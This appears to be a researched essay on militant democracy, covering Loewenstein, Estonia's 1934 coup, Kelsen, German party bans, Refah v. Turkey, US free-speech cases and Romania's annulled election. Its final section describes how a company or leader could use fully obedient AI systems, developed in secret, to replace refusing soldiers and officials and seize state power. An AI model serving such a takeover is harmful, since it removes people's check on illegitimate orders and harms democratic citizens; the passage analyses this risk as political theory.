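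Austria was Loewenstein's example of failure. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss banned subversive movements of every kind in 1933. Then, in February 1934, he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. Loewenstein condemned him and predicted that Austria would become a vassal of Nazi Germany. Germany annexed it in March 1938. Loewenstein's criticism depends on distinguishing a government that removes enemies of democracy from one that removes its own rivals. He thought Estonia's government was the first kind.

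### Estonia from 1934 to 1940

In Loewenstein's account, Estonian democracy narrowly escaped a movement of war veterans that he described as a replica of the Nazi party. The veterans had pushed through a constitution with a powerful head of state and then planned a coup, but the head of government, Konstantin Päts, used the new powers against them first. When Loewenstein wrote, Päts was ruling with almost unlimited authority through a single party. Loewenstein nevertheless held that the suspension of constitutional government was "clearly meant to be of transitional character" and that a democratic constitution was on the way. He concluded from Estonia that undemocratic methods could preserve democracy.

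Later research contradicts much of this. The historian Peeter Kenkmann compared reports that diplomats from six countries sent home at the time. According to his *No Sensational Disclosures*, 73 percent of voters in an October 1933 referendum approved the veterans' constitution, which Päts himself supported. Päts then became prime minister of a transitional government whose main task was to put the constitution into effect. Elections for head of state and parliament were due in April 1934, and candidates for head of state needed 10,000 signatures. By 11 March, the veterans' candidate, Andres Larka, had 52,436 and Päts had 8,969. Kenkmann points out that signatures are a poor measure of votes, but the gap may have alarmed Päts.

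On 12 March, Päts declared a six-month state of emergency, closed the veterans' league and arrested several hundred of its leading members. The University of Central Arkansas' *Estonia (1920-1940)* puts the number at about 425. Päts told parliament that the veterans had been planning to seize power and that the people were suffering from a "serious illness". A week after the coup, he postponed the elections. Investigators found no evidence of a plot. In June 1935, a court found 37 veterans guilty only of waging a political fight so bitter that it endangered public security, and gave them short suspended sentences.

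The foreign diplomats were convinced that Päts had acted because he feared losing the election. Their view deserves weight because they reached it even though, as Kenkmann found, most of their information came from the veterans' political opponents, who had good reason to support the official story. The political scientist Juan Linz, however, thought that without the coup Estonia would have had an undemocratic system in which a fascist movement played an important part. This is possible, since the veterans campaigned aggressively and the constitution they wrote gave the head of state great power. But Estonian historians who have studied the veterans' league find little in common between it and the Italian fascists or the Nazis. Loewenstein also reported a second plot, in December 1935, but it cannot justify what Päts did in 1934, because by then he had already banned the movement and cancelled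 the elections.

The emergency did not end as Loewenstein expected. In September 1934, Päts extended it for a year. When parliament met that autumn and some members criticised him, he cut the session short. His deputy, Kaarel Eenpalu, said parliament was in a state of silence, and Kenkmann (2024), in *Autoritaarrežiimi areng Eestis aastatel 1934–1940*, traces the Estonian name for these years, the "era of silence", to that remark. Päts ruled by decree without a parliament for the next few years. A new constitution took effect in January 1938, as Loewenstein had expected, but the emergency continued under it.

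*Universal Means of Governance* (2018), another of Kenkmann's articles, traces the emergency to its end. In April 1938, shortly before a new parliament met, Päts issued a decree that removed from emergency law every reference to war or other existential danger to the system of government. He could now declare an emergency to protect public order, largely at his own discretion. Officials argued that the people were not yet "cured" and later that the war in Europe made the powers necessary. They hinted that they might end the emergency if ordinary laws could protect the state, but the lower chamber rejected two government bills on political associations and state security. Päts extended the emergency again in September 1939. Kenkmann found no direct evidence that anyone in government planned to end it.

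In the summer of 1940, the Soviet Union forced Estonia to accept a new government, which immediately used the emergency powers already in force against Päts's associates and the democratic opposition. Kenkmann also argues that six years without free politics had left people resigned and unorganised, which made resistance harder. The Soviet Union would very probably have taken Estonia whatever its constitution, as it did Latvia and Lithuania, so authoritarian rule did not cause the loss of independence. But it did not obviously protect the country either, although Päts's government gave security as its reason for keeping it.

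In the summer of 1933, Päts's predecessor, Jaan Tõnisson, had imposed an emergency against the same movement of veterans. He lost the October referendum and resigned, and the emergency ended that month. The law and the supposed danger were similar to those of 1934, but voters could still defeat the government that had declared the emergency. After March 1934, no election could remove Päts. Finnish voters could still replace their leaders, and the presidency changed hands in 1937.

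### "Authoritarian" democracy

Loewenstein saw the new powers as more than a brief interruption of normal politics. He ended the second article by saying that liberal democracy suited only "the political aristocrats among the nations" and was losing the masses. He said democracies had to become "disciplined" or even "authoritarian", at least until society had adjusted to the technological age. By this he meant a strong executive run by liberal-minded men for the sake of human dignity and freedom. He counted Britain, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, the Irish Free State and Estonia among the countries moving that way, so the label covered anything from a powerful cabinet to one-party rule.

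Loewenstein's condition was that constitutional processes make the leaders "ultimately and irrevocably responsible to the people". This comes close to Popper's requirement that the public control the government. If Loewenstein had applied this condition strictly, he could not have used Estonia as an example of success, because the people had no way of holding Päts responsible. He accepted a promise of future responsibility instead. He also did not say who should enforce the condition once a government had suspended elections, parliament and the press.

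The political theorist Mariano Croce argues in *Democracy* that Loewenstein defended the procedures of liberal government and relied on a small elite loyal to liberal values, without explaining which values justified excluding people. Croce compares him with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who argued before 1933 that the state should ban both the Nazis and the communists, and then joined the Nazis. Croce rejects Schmitt's idea of democracy, which depended on excluding minorities, but thinks Schmitt was more candid than Loewenstein in admitting that a constitution requires people to accept certain values in advance and excludes those who refuse. In Croce's view, Loewenstein hid this choice by treating opponents as criminals.

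The lack of a clear standard affected Loewenstein's later judgments too. In *Democratising militant democracy?*, Nitzschner notes that Loewenstein praised the militancy of autocratic regimes in Latin America in the 1940s. That position is easy to reach for someone who values a government for fighting fascists and looks less closely at whether citizens can remove it.

### Kelsen's refusal

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist whom the Nazis persecuted because of his Jewish origins, rejected this whole approach. He published his best-known statement on the subject in 1932, as the Weimar Republic was failing and before Loewenstein's articles appeared. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) quotes from it at length. Kelsen knew that democracy defends itself less well than any other form of government and may have to tolerate a movement that intends to destroy it,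 but he held that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority has stopped being a democracy. He wrote that one "has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking", and that democracy's supporters must not use dictatorship to save it.

Baume and Ragazzoni trace this position to four parts of Kelsen's theory. First, as a relativist, he thought nobody could prove a political value absolutely right, so the state had to give every opinion equal regard. Second, he thought majority rule was the fairest rule because, when no one can know the absolute good, it brings the law into agreement with as many people as possible. Third, he expected majorities and minorities to compromise, which would keep extreme policies in check. Fourth, he thought every political conviction should be able to compete openly for public support, partly because open argument lets people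 express political emotions that a dictatorship represses. He was more hopeful about emotion in democratic politics than Loewenstein was.

Kelsen defended tolerance only for peaceful opinion. He accepted that the law must forbid force, so his argument does not rule out Loewenstein's bans on private armies, military training and stockpiles of weapons. The two men disagreed about banning parties that stay peaceful and about laws against insulting the state. Kelsen admitted that the line between spreading an idea and preparing a coup is hard to draw. He believed that democracy depended on finding that line, and that a democracy unable to bear the risk of drawing it was not worth defending.

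His critics have attacked each part of this. Incitement can lead directly to violence, so the line between speech and action may not hold. Some minorities, such as linguistic ones, can never expect to become the majority, and a majority that knows this has little reason to compromise with them. Hermann Heller, a Weimar jurist, warned that relations between majority and minority could turn into a violent struggle. Gustav Radbruch, another German jurist, had shared Kelsen's relativism but wrote in 1934 that a democracy should not tolerate opinions that claim to be absolute and ignore the rules of the democratic game.

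In a two-part article of 1935, where he first used the phrase "militant democracy", Loewenstein replied that nobody can blame a democracy for using a little of the coercion that its enemy will use without hesitation. This does not quite answer Kelsen, whose point was about what a democracy is, not whether its conduct is excusable. Finland is a better reply, because it restricted parties and speech and its voters could still change the government afterwards. A democracy can therefore use some undemocratic means without giving itself up.

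However, Kelsen's strongest sentence was about a government that defies the majority, and Finland's extremists never had a majority. Loewenstein, too, assumed that most people in the surviving democracies still opposed fascism. Kelsen's and Loewenstein's positions conflict most sharply when the movement facing a ban is about to win. Popper held that no majority may abolish the means of dismissing a government, while Kelsen would have let the majority decide. A government's motives are also hardest to trust in this case, because defending democracy and staying in office require the same action.

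Two recent theorists, Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, build on this worry. As Baume and Ragazzoni explain, they argue that no democratic procedure can decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, so the decision is partly arbitrary and those in power can use it to remove competitors. In their phrase, the medicine "must not be more dangerous than the infirmity". Baume and Ragazzoni think procedures can help, and point out that Swiss voters agreed in a 2020 referendum to extend the law against racism to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. The example shows that a majority can set limits on what people may say, but it is less helpful for dealing with a government that, like Estonia's, bans its rivals because it expects the majority to choose them.

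## What must a state show a court before it may act in democracy's defence?

Konstantin Päts decided for himself that his opponents were a danger to Estonia when they looked likely to beat him in an election. Loewenstein was content to let governments make that judgment, with courts at most checking how they applied the law. Several European constitutions written after 1945 kept the power to act against democracy's enemies but took the final decision away from the government. Under these constitutions, a government that wants to ban a party has to bring evidence to judges, who can refuse, so much depends on what evidence the judges require.

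### Germany's Basic Law

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, protects the "free democratic basic order". Three of its articles let the state restrict people who attack that order, and each gives judges a different role.

Under Article 9, an interior minister can ban an association, such as a club, foundation or movement that does not stand for election, if it breaks the criminal law or works against the constitutional order. *12 Thesen zum NPD-Urteil* explains that a state's minister handles associations active only in that state, and the federal minister handles the rest. The association can sue, but usually only after the ban has taken effect. In July 2024, the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser, banned the publisher of the far-right magazine *Compact*, and police searched its offices. The Federal Administrative Court let the magazine resume four weeks later and lifted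 the ban in June 2025. The judges found statements that violated human dignity but did not think these dominated the organisation's work.

Under Article 18, individuals who abuse freedoms such as expression, teaching or assembly to fight the free democratic basic order forfeit them, but only the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) may declare the forfeiture. Federal governments applied for a forfeiture four times in the twentieth century, and the Court refused every time.

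Article 21 of the Basic Law made political parties constitutional institutions, whereas the Weimar constitution had treated them with suspicion, as *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* explains. A party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it is working to weaken or remove the free democratic basic order, or to put the survival of the state at risk. The government and the two chambers of parliament may apply for a ban, but only the Constitutional Court can impose one, and six of the eight judges in the panel must agree. Until the Court bans a party, no official may move against its existence, however hostile it is. The Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) explains that the Basic Law accepts the danger such a party poses in the meantime for the sake of political freedom.

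By 2017 the Court had received five applications to ban parties. It banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 1994 it held that the Free German Workers' Party, a tiny neo-Nazi group, was not a party. A few months later the federal interior minister banned the group as an association, which did not require a ruling from the Court. The other two applications concerned the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD).

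Other countries also gave the decision to judges. Turkey has let its constitutional court dissolve parties since its 1961 constitution, and Spain gave the power to a special chamber of its Supreme Court in 2002.

### The Communist Party and the NPD

Konrad Adenauer's government applied to ban the Communist Party in November 1951. The party had won 5.7 percent of the vote in the first federal election, in 1949. By the time the Court banned it in August 1956, its vote had fallen to 2.2 percent, it had lost all its seats in the federal parliament, and its membership had dropped from several hundred thousand after the war to fewer than 100,000. The judges held that a hostile doctrine was not enough for a ban, and that a party also had to take an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the existing order. But a party that did so could be unconstitutional even if, as far as anyone could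 tell, it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

The NPD was also small. It had 28,000 members at its peak in 1969 and 5,048 at the end of 2013. It won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and 1.0 percent in the 2014 European election, and by 2016 it had lost its last seats in the state parliaments. It held about 350 of the country's more than 200,000 local council seats.

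The first attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2003 because the intelligence agencies had informants in the party's leadership, which made it hard to tell how much of the evidence the state had helped to produce. When the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, tried again in December 2013, it had to prove that the agencies had withdrawn their informants from the party's executive committees and had not spied on its legal strategy.

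In 2017 the judges set out what else an applicant must prove.

1. The party attacks something indispensable to a free democracy, which the judges limited to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign for a monarchy, for abolishing the federal states, or for replacing parliament with referendums.
2. The evidence concerns the party itself. What leaders do generally counts against the party. What ordinary members do counts only if they act in a political context and the party approves or condones it.
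3. The party acts systematically towards its aim. Holding or professing an opinion is not enough, although the party need not break any law.
4. There are specific and weighty indications that the party could succeed. Lawyers call this requirement potentiality, and *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), a commentary on the judgment, treats it as the basis of a new system for party bans.

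The NPD met the first three conditions. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, in which everyone else would have had almost no rights, and it worked towards that goal according to a plan. It failed the fourth because no other party would form a coalition with it, and its rallies against asylum seekers lost most of their audience once people realised the party was behind them. At one series of events in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, attendance fell from about 600 to 120.

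Potentiality does not depend only on votes. The judges said that a party will usually meet the condition if it uses force or creates an "atmosphere of fear" that keeps people out of politics, even in one region. The Bundesrat tried to prove this too, and the judges examined each piece of its evidence. They refused to blame the party for the 1,031 offences against asylum seekers' homes in 2015 merely because its propaganda had contributed to a hostile climate. A list of 57 convictions of party officials covered 25 years and consisted mostly of petty or propaganda offences. A psychologist's collection of accounts of threats lacked dates, places and names. That left 20 violent offences in more than ten years, most of them scuffles on the fringes of political events.

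The Court said it was departing from the 1956 ruling. Judged by votes alone, the Communists would probably have escaped a ban under the new test, since they had hardly more voters than the NPD. A defender of the old ban could reply that East Germany and the Soviet Union supported the Communists, so their prospects did not depend on West German voters. The judges of 1956 did not have to decide whether that support gave the party a realistic chance of success.

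Potentiality means that the state cannot ban a party while it is weak, and once the party is strong, a ban affects millions of voters and may provoke the unrest it was meant to prevent. The Court tried to reduce this difficulty by requiring only that the party's success be possible, not probable. In the judges' view, a state that waited until the abolition of the democratic order was probable would ignore the lesson of the Nazis' rise. The Bundestag's *Das NPD-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17. Januar 2017*, a parliamentary briefing, concludes that the Court nevertheless raised the hurdles for a ban, and points to its hint that parliament could create milder sanctions by amending the Basic Law. Within months, parliament amended it to let the Court cut off state funding to hostile parties, including weak ones. In January 2024 the Court excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat,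 from public funding for six years.

### The Welfare Party in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a state's ban on a party violates the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 11 protects freedom of association. Its leading judgment on such bans concerns a party far stronger than either of the German ones.

Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, was a Turkish Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan. It won about 22 percent of the vote in December 1995 and became the largest party in parliament. Erbakan became prime minister of a coalition government in June 1996. An opinion poll in January 1997 put the party's support at 38 percent and, according to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, projected that it might win 67 percent at the next general election. Erbakan resigned in June 1997 under pressure from the army. In January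 1998 Turkey's constitutional court dissolved the party for acting against the principle of secularism and barred Erbakan and several colleagues from party politics for five years.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the judges upheld the dissolution. They started from the wording of Article 11, under which a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. "Necessary" here means that the restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. To decide whether there was a pressing social need, the Court asked three questions, which Lexploria, a legal research service, summarises:

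- Was there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent?
- Could the Court attribute the acts and statements of leaders and members to the whole party?
- Did those acts and statements together give a clear picture of a model of society that is incompatible with a democratic society?

The evidence for the last two was mostly speeches. Erbakan had proposed that each religious community should live under its own legal system, and had said publicly that the only open question about his party's new order was whether it would come peacefully or with bloodshed. Other members of parliament had called for Islamic law, and the party did not discipline them until the case against it was under way. The Court inferred the imminence of the risk mainly from the party's popularity, since nothing would have stopped the party from carrying out such a programme if it had governed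 without a coalition partner. The Law and Pluralism database's entry on *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* records the Court's principle that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to dismantle democracy.

The 17 judges of the Grand Chamber were unanimous in 2003, but three of the seven judges who first heard the case in 2001 thought the measures disproportionate, according to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. The party had led the government for a year without introducing religious law, which is evidence against an imminent risk, although its coalition partner would hardly have agreed to it. The dissolution also failed to keep the party's politicians out of office. By the time of the final judgment, the Justice and Development Party, which former Refah members had founded, was already leading Turkey's government.

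The German judges argued in 2017 that their test was at least as strict as Strasbourg's. They did not think a "sufficiently imminent" risk required a party to be about to succeed, since Strasbourg had upheld bans on small Basque parties that condoned terrorism. Some German lawyers disagree and think that possible success is not enough to make a risk imminent. Strasbourg has also overturned bans on minor parties, partly because they had no real chance of changing anything. In two Turkish cases it found the ban disproportionate because the state had dissolved a whole party over a few statements in support of violence.

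### Dennis and Brandenburg

In the United States, the Supreme Court first accepted a similar kind of prevention and later abandoned it.

In 1949 a federal jury convicted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law that made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. The prosecution accused them of conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate such an overthrow, not of attempting one, and much of the evidence concerned the books they taught from. An appeals court upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, and the Supreme Court did the same by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

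Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's test. In each case, courts must ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies "such invasion of free speech as is necessary to avoid the danger". If *G* is the gravity of the threatened harm, *P* its probability and *R* the harm the necessary restriction does to free speech, the state may act when *G* × *P* is greater than *R*. A threat ten times as grave justifies the same restriction at a tenth of the probability. The formula has no term for time, so a distant danger can count as much as a near one. Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed", and that Congress could prevent even an attempt doomed by its small numbers. The German judges of 1956 reached much the same conclusion.

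The formula is less exact than it looks, because Hand gave no units for any of the quantities and nobody estimated the probability that eleven communists would bring down the government. Vinson instead cited the tense state of the world and what communists had done in other countries. Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that communists were the least successful peddlers of a political idea in the United States, and that the evidence did not show that their speech was dangerous. In 1957 the Court narrowed the Smith Act by distinguishing teaching a doctrine from urging people to act, and most of the remaining prosecutions collapsed.

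The modern rule comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally, where he said that "revengeance" might have to be taken if the government went on suppressing the white race. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and also "likely to incite or produce such action".

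The prosecutor must therefore show that the speaker aimed to produce lawless action, that it would follow almost at once, and that it was likely. The severity of the threatened harm is not part of the test, so it cannot make up for a remote danger. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court applied this test to a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, or again, and held that talk of illegal action at some indefinite future time remained protected. The Court has never formally overruled *Dennis*, and the *Brandenburg* opinion cited it as consistent with the new rule, though that is a generous reading of *Dennis*.

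Brandenburg limits laws against advocacy but leaves the state free to punish violence, illegal stockpiling of arms and actual conspiracies to commit crimes. It offers no protection against a party that intends to win an election and then abolish elections by a vote of parliament, because such a party does not urge anyone to break the law. Article 21 of Germany's Basic Law is aimed at such parties. Americans who want to stop one have to rely on the constitution's separation of powers, the courts and other voters.

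### The four steps of proportionality

Proportionality is a four-step test that courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries apply to limits on fundamental rights. It falls between a rigid rule such as Brandenburg's and an open comparison such as Hand's. A 1958 German Constitutional Court case about pharmacies shows how it works. Lawyers had not yet arranged the test in its present form, but the judges' reasons fit it well.

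Officials refused a pharmacist a licence to open a shop in Traunreut, a small town in Bavaria. State law allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed one and it would not seriously damage the business of existing ones. Bavaria argued that too many pharmacies would compete for too few customers, and that owners short of money would neglect their duties and sell medicines carelessly.

1. Legitimate aim. Judges ask whether the state is pursuing a purpose the constitution allows. Public health qualifies, but protecting established pharmacists from competition would not.
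2. Suitability. The restriction must help to achieve the aim, at least to some extent. Keeping the number of pharmacies down might make their owners more secure and therefore more careful. Most laws pass this step, though the judges doubted the theory, since Switzerland let pharmacists open shops freely and had not suffered for it.
3. Necessity. No milder measure may work equally well. Bavaria's law failed here, because the state could inspect pharmacies, restrict advertising and control the sale of medicines directly, without preventing a qualified person from opening a shop.
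4. Balance. If no milder measure works as well, judges still compare what the restriction costs with what it gains. The pharmacist would have lost the chance to run his own business for reasons he could do nothing about. For a restriction this severe, the Court demanded grave dangers to an exceptionally important public interest, which the state must prove or show to be highly probable.

Critics of the last step, including the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, object that judges have no common scale for weighing a right against a public benefit, so the result depends on their own preferences. Hand's formula has the same difficulty. But in a proportionality case the state must pass the earlier steps first, and a court can often decide at the third step, where the question of whether inspections would work is largely one of fact.

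Courts also have to decide how far to trust the forecast behind a preventive law. In 1979, when employers challenged a law that gave workers seats on company boards, the German Constitutional Court described three levels of review. It may ask only whether parliament was obviously wrong, ask whether the forecast was reasonable given the information available, or, in the most serious cases, examine the substance closely. The level depends on the subject, how much parliament could know, and the importance of what is at stake. A legislature may therefore act under uncertainty, but it needs stronger reasons the more it restricts rights.

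Party bans in Germany are an exception. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held in 2017 that it may not add a separate proportionality test, because Article 21 requires it to dissolve any party that meets the conditions for a ban. Strict conditions must therefore limit bans in the way that balancing does elsewhere. The Strasbourg court does apply proportionality to party bans, though it usually finds a ban proportionate once it has found a pressing social need.

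### The AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) presents the opposite problem to the NPD. It came second in the February 2025 federal election with 20.8 percent of the vote and has seats in 15 of the 16 state parliaments, so almost nobody could call its success impossible. The dispute is about what the party as a whole wants.

The dispute over the AfD has so far been about how to classify the party. The domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, classifies organisations in three stages: a case to examine, a suspected extremist case and a confirmed one. In 2021 it moved to treat the AfD as a suspected case, and the courts upheld this. On 2 May 2025 it announced that the AfD was confirmed as right-wing extremist, saying that the party did not regard German citizens with roots in Muslim countries as equal members of the nation. A new government took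 office four days later, and Euronews' *Verwaltungsgericht stoppt AfD-Einstufung als rechtsextrem vorerst* (2026) reports criticism that Faeser, the outgoing interior minister, had the finding published without the ministry's usual detailed review.

The AfD sued on 5 May 2025. The party complained that the agency had not heard it beforehand and had shown it the report only after it sued. It also argued that the state might have produced some of the evidence itself through informants, the flaw that ended the first NPD case. While the urgent application was pending, the agency agreed not to use the label in public, according to ZDFheute's *Gericht urteilt*.

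On 26 February 2026, an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop classifying the AfD as confirmed extremist until the first ruling in the main case, and to delete its announcement of the classification (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026). The judges were sufficiently certain that there were efforts within the party directed against the free democratic basic order, but were not persuaded that these efforts made the party's overall character hostile to the constitution. Berliner Zeitung's *AfD-Einstufung durch Verfassungsschutz vor Gericht* describes this as the gap between strong suspicion and sufficient certainty. The federal administrative judges had lifted the ban on *Compact* for a similar reason.

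The interior ministry did not appeal. The Cologne court plans to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, and either side can then appeal to two higher courts. The agency may submit new evidence, including covert surveillance findings, which it had not given the court in the urgent proceedings. Meanwhile the AfD remains a suspected case, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März*, so the agency can still use informants against it. The evidence may also differ between branches. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (2026), an appeal court refused to suspend the Lower Saxony agency's decision to upgrade its classification of the party's branch there.

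None of these courts can ban the AfD. If the government or either chamber applied for a ban, the Constitutional Court would gather its own evidence, but it would also have to decide whether statements by many members establish a party's aims.

### Romania's annulled election

In 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled an entire presidential election four days after confirming the first-round result. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, came first on 24 November with 23 percent of the vote, having declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, undeclared payments to people who promoted him, and signs of involvement by a foreign state. The court annulled the election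 on 6 December, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote. It acted on its own initiative and did not hear Georgescu first.

The judges found that hidden digital promotion and undeclared money had distorted the vote and broken the rule that candidates must have equal opportunities. They had to rely on short intelligence summaries with few details that an outsider could check. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, whose paid campaign had ended up helping Georgescu. This does not rule out foreign interference, but a hearing might have brought such facts to light.

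In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published a report on when courts may cancel elections. It accepted that they may do so in exceptional cases, including over online campaigning and hidden finance. But it said a court should not rely only on classified intelligence, should state exactly which violations it found and on what evidence, and should let the parties respond. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his case inadmissible because the Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures and not a presidency such as Romania's. No international court has therefore examined the evidence.

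The annulment still stands. Election officials barred Georgescu from the new election, and the constitutional court upheld their decision. In May 2025 another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with 41 percent but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who received 54 percent. In September 2025 prosecutors sent Georgescu for trial on charges of acting against the constitutional order, which he denies.

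Unlike Estonians in 1934, Romanians got their election within six months, and a candidate whom the establishment feared could have won it. The court's mistake, if it made one, was therefore much easier to correct than a party ban or an open-ended emergency, though not for Georgescu. The court also had a reason to act quickly, because the country might have elected him two days later, and removing a sitting president would have been far harder than repeating a vote. But that reason applies only to the decision to stop the runoff. It does not explain why the court gave no fuller account of its evidence afterwards, or why nobody let Georgescu answer it.

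In Cologne, the AfD has been able to contest the agency's report sentence by sentence and has pointed out factual errors in it. Such careful review takes time. By the planned start of the main hearing, 22 months will have passed since the agency announced its finding, and voters in Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt will have elected new state parliaments without knowing whether the agency was right.

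## Does the case for militant democracy carry over to AI developers?

The German, Strasbourg and Romanian court cases concerned parties and candidates seeking election, whereas a company can build a dangerous AI system without winning any votes. Schupmann defines militant democracy as the use of entrenched constitutional rules to deny antidemocrats, in advance, the legal democratic means of overturning a democracy. Read literally, this definition excludes AI developers, because they do not rely on those means. But a good reason for restricting parties might also be a good reason for restricting companies. Theorists have offered three main reasons, which have different implications for AI.

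### Enemies, self-correction and participation

Loewenstein justified suspending rights by comparing the fight against fascism to a war. In *The Foundations of Militant Democracy*, Cliteur and Rijpkema (2012) point out that this comparison does not explain why a state may suspend the rights of its own citizens. A democracy at war faces another state, but a party that lawfully takes part in elections belongs to the democracy it wants to abolish. Loewenstein also left it unclear in 1937 whether he meant peaceful parties. He wrote mostly about movements with militias, and in a 1938 study he counted a movement as subversive only if it was prepared to use violence, which excluded movements that relied on lawful propaganda and the ballot.

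In September 1936 the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh gave his inaugural lecture as a professor at the University of Amsterdam. His subject was the democratic state and its non-democratic parties. He found it obvious that a state may treat a party that plans to break the law as an enemy. He thought the hard question, and the only interesting one, was what to do about a party that plans to end democracy peacefully, by winning a majority and amending the constitution through the proper procedure.

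Van den Bergh had once believed, like Kelsen, that a democracy must give every political idea an equal chance, including the idea of abolishing democracy. He changed his mind because he saw the capacity for self-correction as a main characteristic of democracy. The people who make the decisions also live with the results, and they can revoke any decision that turns out badly except the decision to abolish democracy. A democracy may therefore treat all ideas equally except the idea of its own abolition. Rijpkema's *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein* reports that the newspaper *Haagsche Post* headed its article on the lecture "How can I get rid of you again?" Popper later put much the same question at the centre of his political philosophy.

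One objection is that a people should be free to end its democracy, as some believe a person should be free to end their own life. Cliteur and Rijpkema reply that, unlike a person who commits suicide, a majority that abolishes democracy also decides for others, including the minority who voted against it and later generations who had no vote.

The Dutch legal theorist Bastiaan Rijpkema developed the lecture into a full theory. As Nitzschner summarises it, democracy is a repeated process of making revocable decisions, and the state may intervene when something fundamentally threatens that process. Rijpkema found a similar idea in a 1933 work by Milan Markovitch, a French contemporary of van den Bergh. Markovitch held that every lawful political change is permissible except one that removes the possibility of further change, and that it makes little difference whether supporters of such a change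 consciously want that result.

People can easily stretch this argument too far, because many decisions are irreversible. Rijpkema mentions a 1787 windmill at Burum, in the Netherlands, that burned down and was rebuilt. The culture minister at first refused to list the replica as a monument because it was not authentic, then gave way after members of parliament protested. No vote could bring back the original mill, but parliament could still argue about what to do next. Van den Bergh was concerned with losing the power to decide, which is much rarer than losing something irreplaceable.

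Alexander Kirshner, a political scientist at Duke University, starts from the premise that everyone has a claim to take part in politics, including people who would deny that claim to others. Cato Unbound, an online debate forum, describes his position as softer than Loewenstein's, because he thinks that antidemocrats also have interests at stake in public decisions and that the state cannot lightly shut them out. A state may exclude a group whose participation threatens other people's rights or representative government, according to Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013). Even then, as Nitzschner explains, the state may only restore the balance of participation, not try to perfect its democracy.

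Kirshner discusses the Democratic Party after the American Civil War, whose Southern supporters used violence and fraud to keep Black citizens from voting while the party continued to contest elections. So Kirshner looks at what a group does to other participants, whereas Loewenstein looked at what a group wanted and van den Bergh at what people could still undo if it succeeded.

### Seizing power with AI

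The AI danger that most resembles those of the 1930s is a person or company using AI to take control of a state. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the Journal of Democracy, warns that a few individuals who controlled superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history, in "blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy".

In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains to Gultasli how this could happen. Leaders have always depended on thousands of people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse an illegal command, and officials can question whether an instruction is lawful or work slowly on it. Popper similarly wrote that even a tyrant has to make concessions to his secret police. Davidson thinks AI could remove this limit, because a developer could build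 systems that obey completely. A head of state could replace the army and much of the civil service with such systems, and a chief executive could direct millions of them to manipulate democratic institutions.

Secrecy makes the danger worse. People notice new data centres, and some American communities already campaign against them, but the public cannot see a company improve its algorithms on chips it already has. Davidson also thinks a leading company might keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them, because the research would put it further ahead. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control the most powerful technology in the world while everyone else knew little about it.

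Davidson is forecasting, and the most dramatic version of his forecast depends on systems that nobody has built yet. But his point about refusal requires only AI systems that can do enough of the work of soldiers and officials, not superintelligence.

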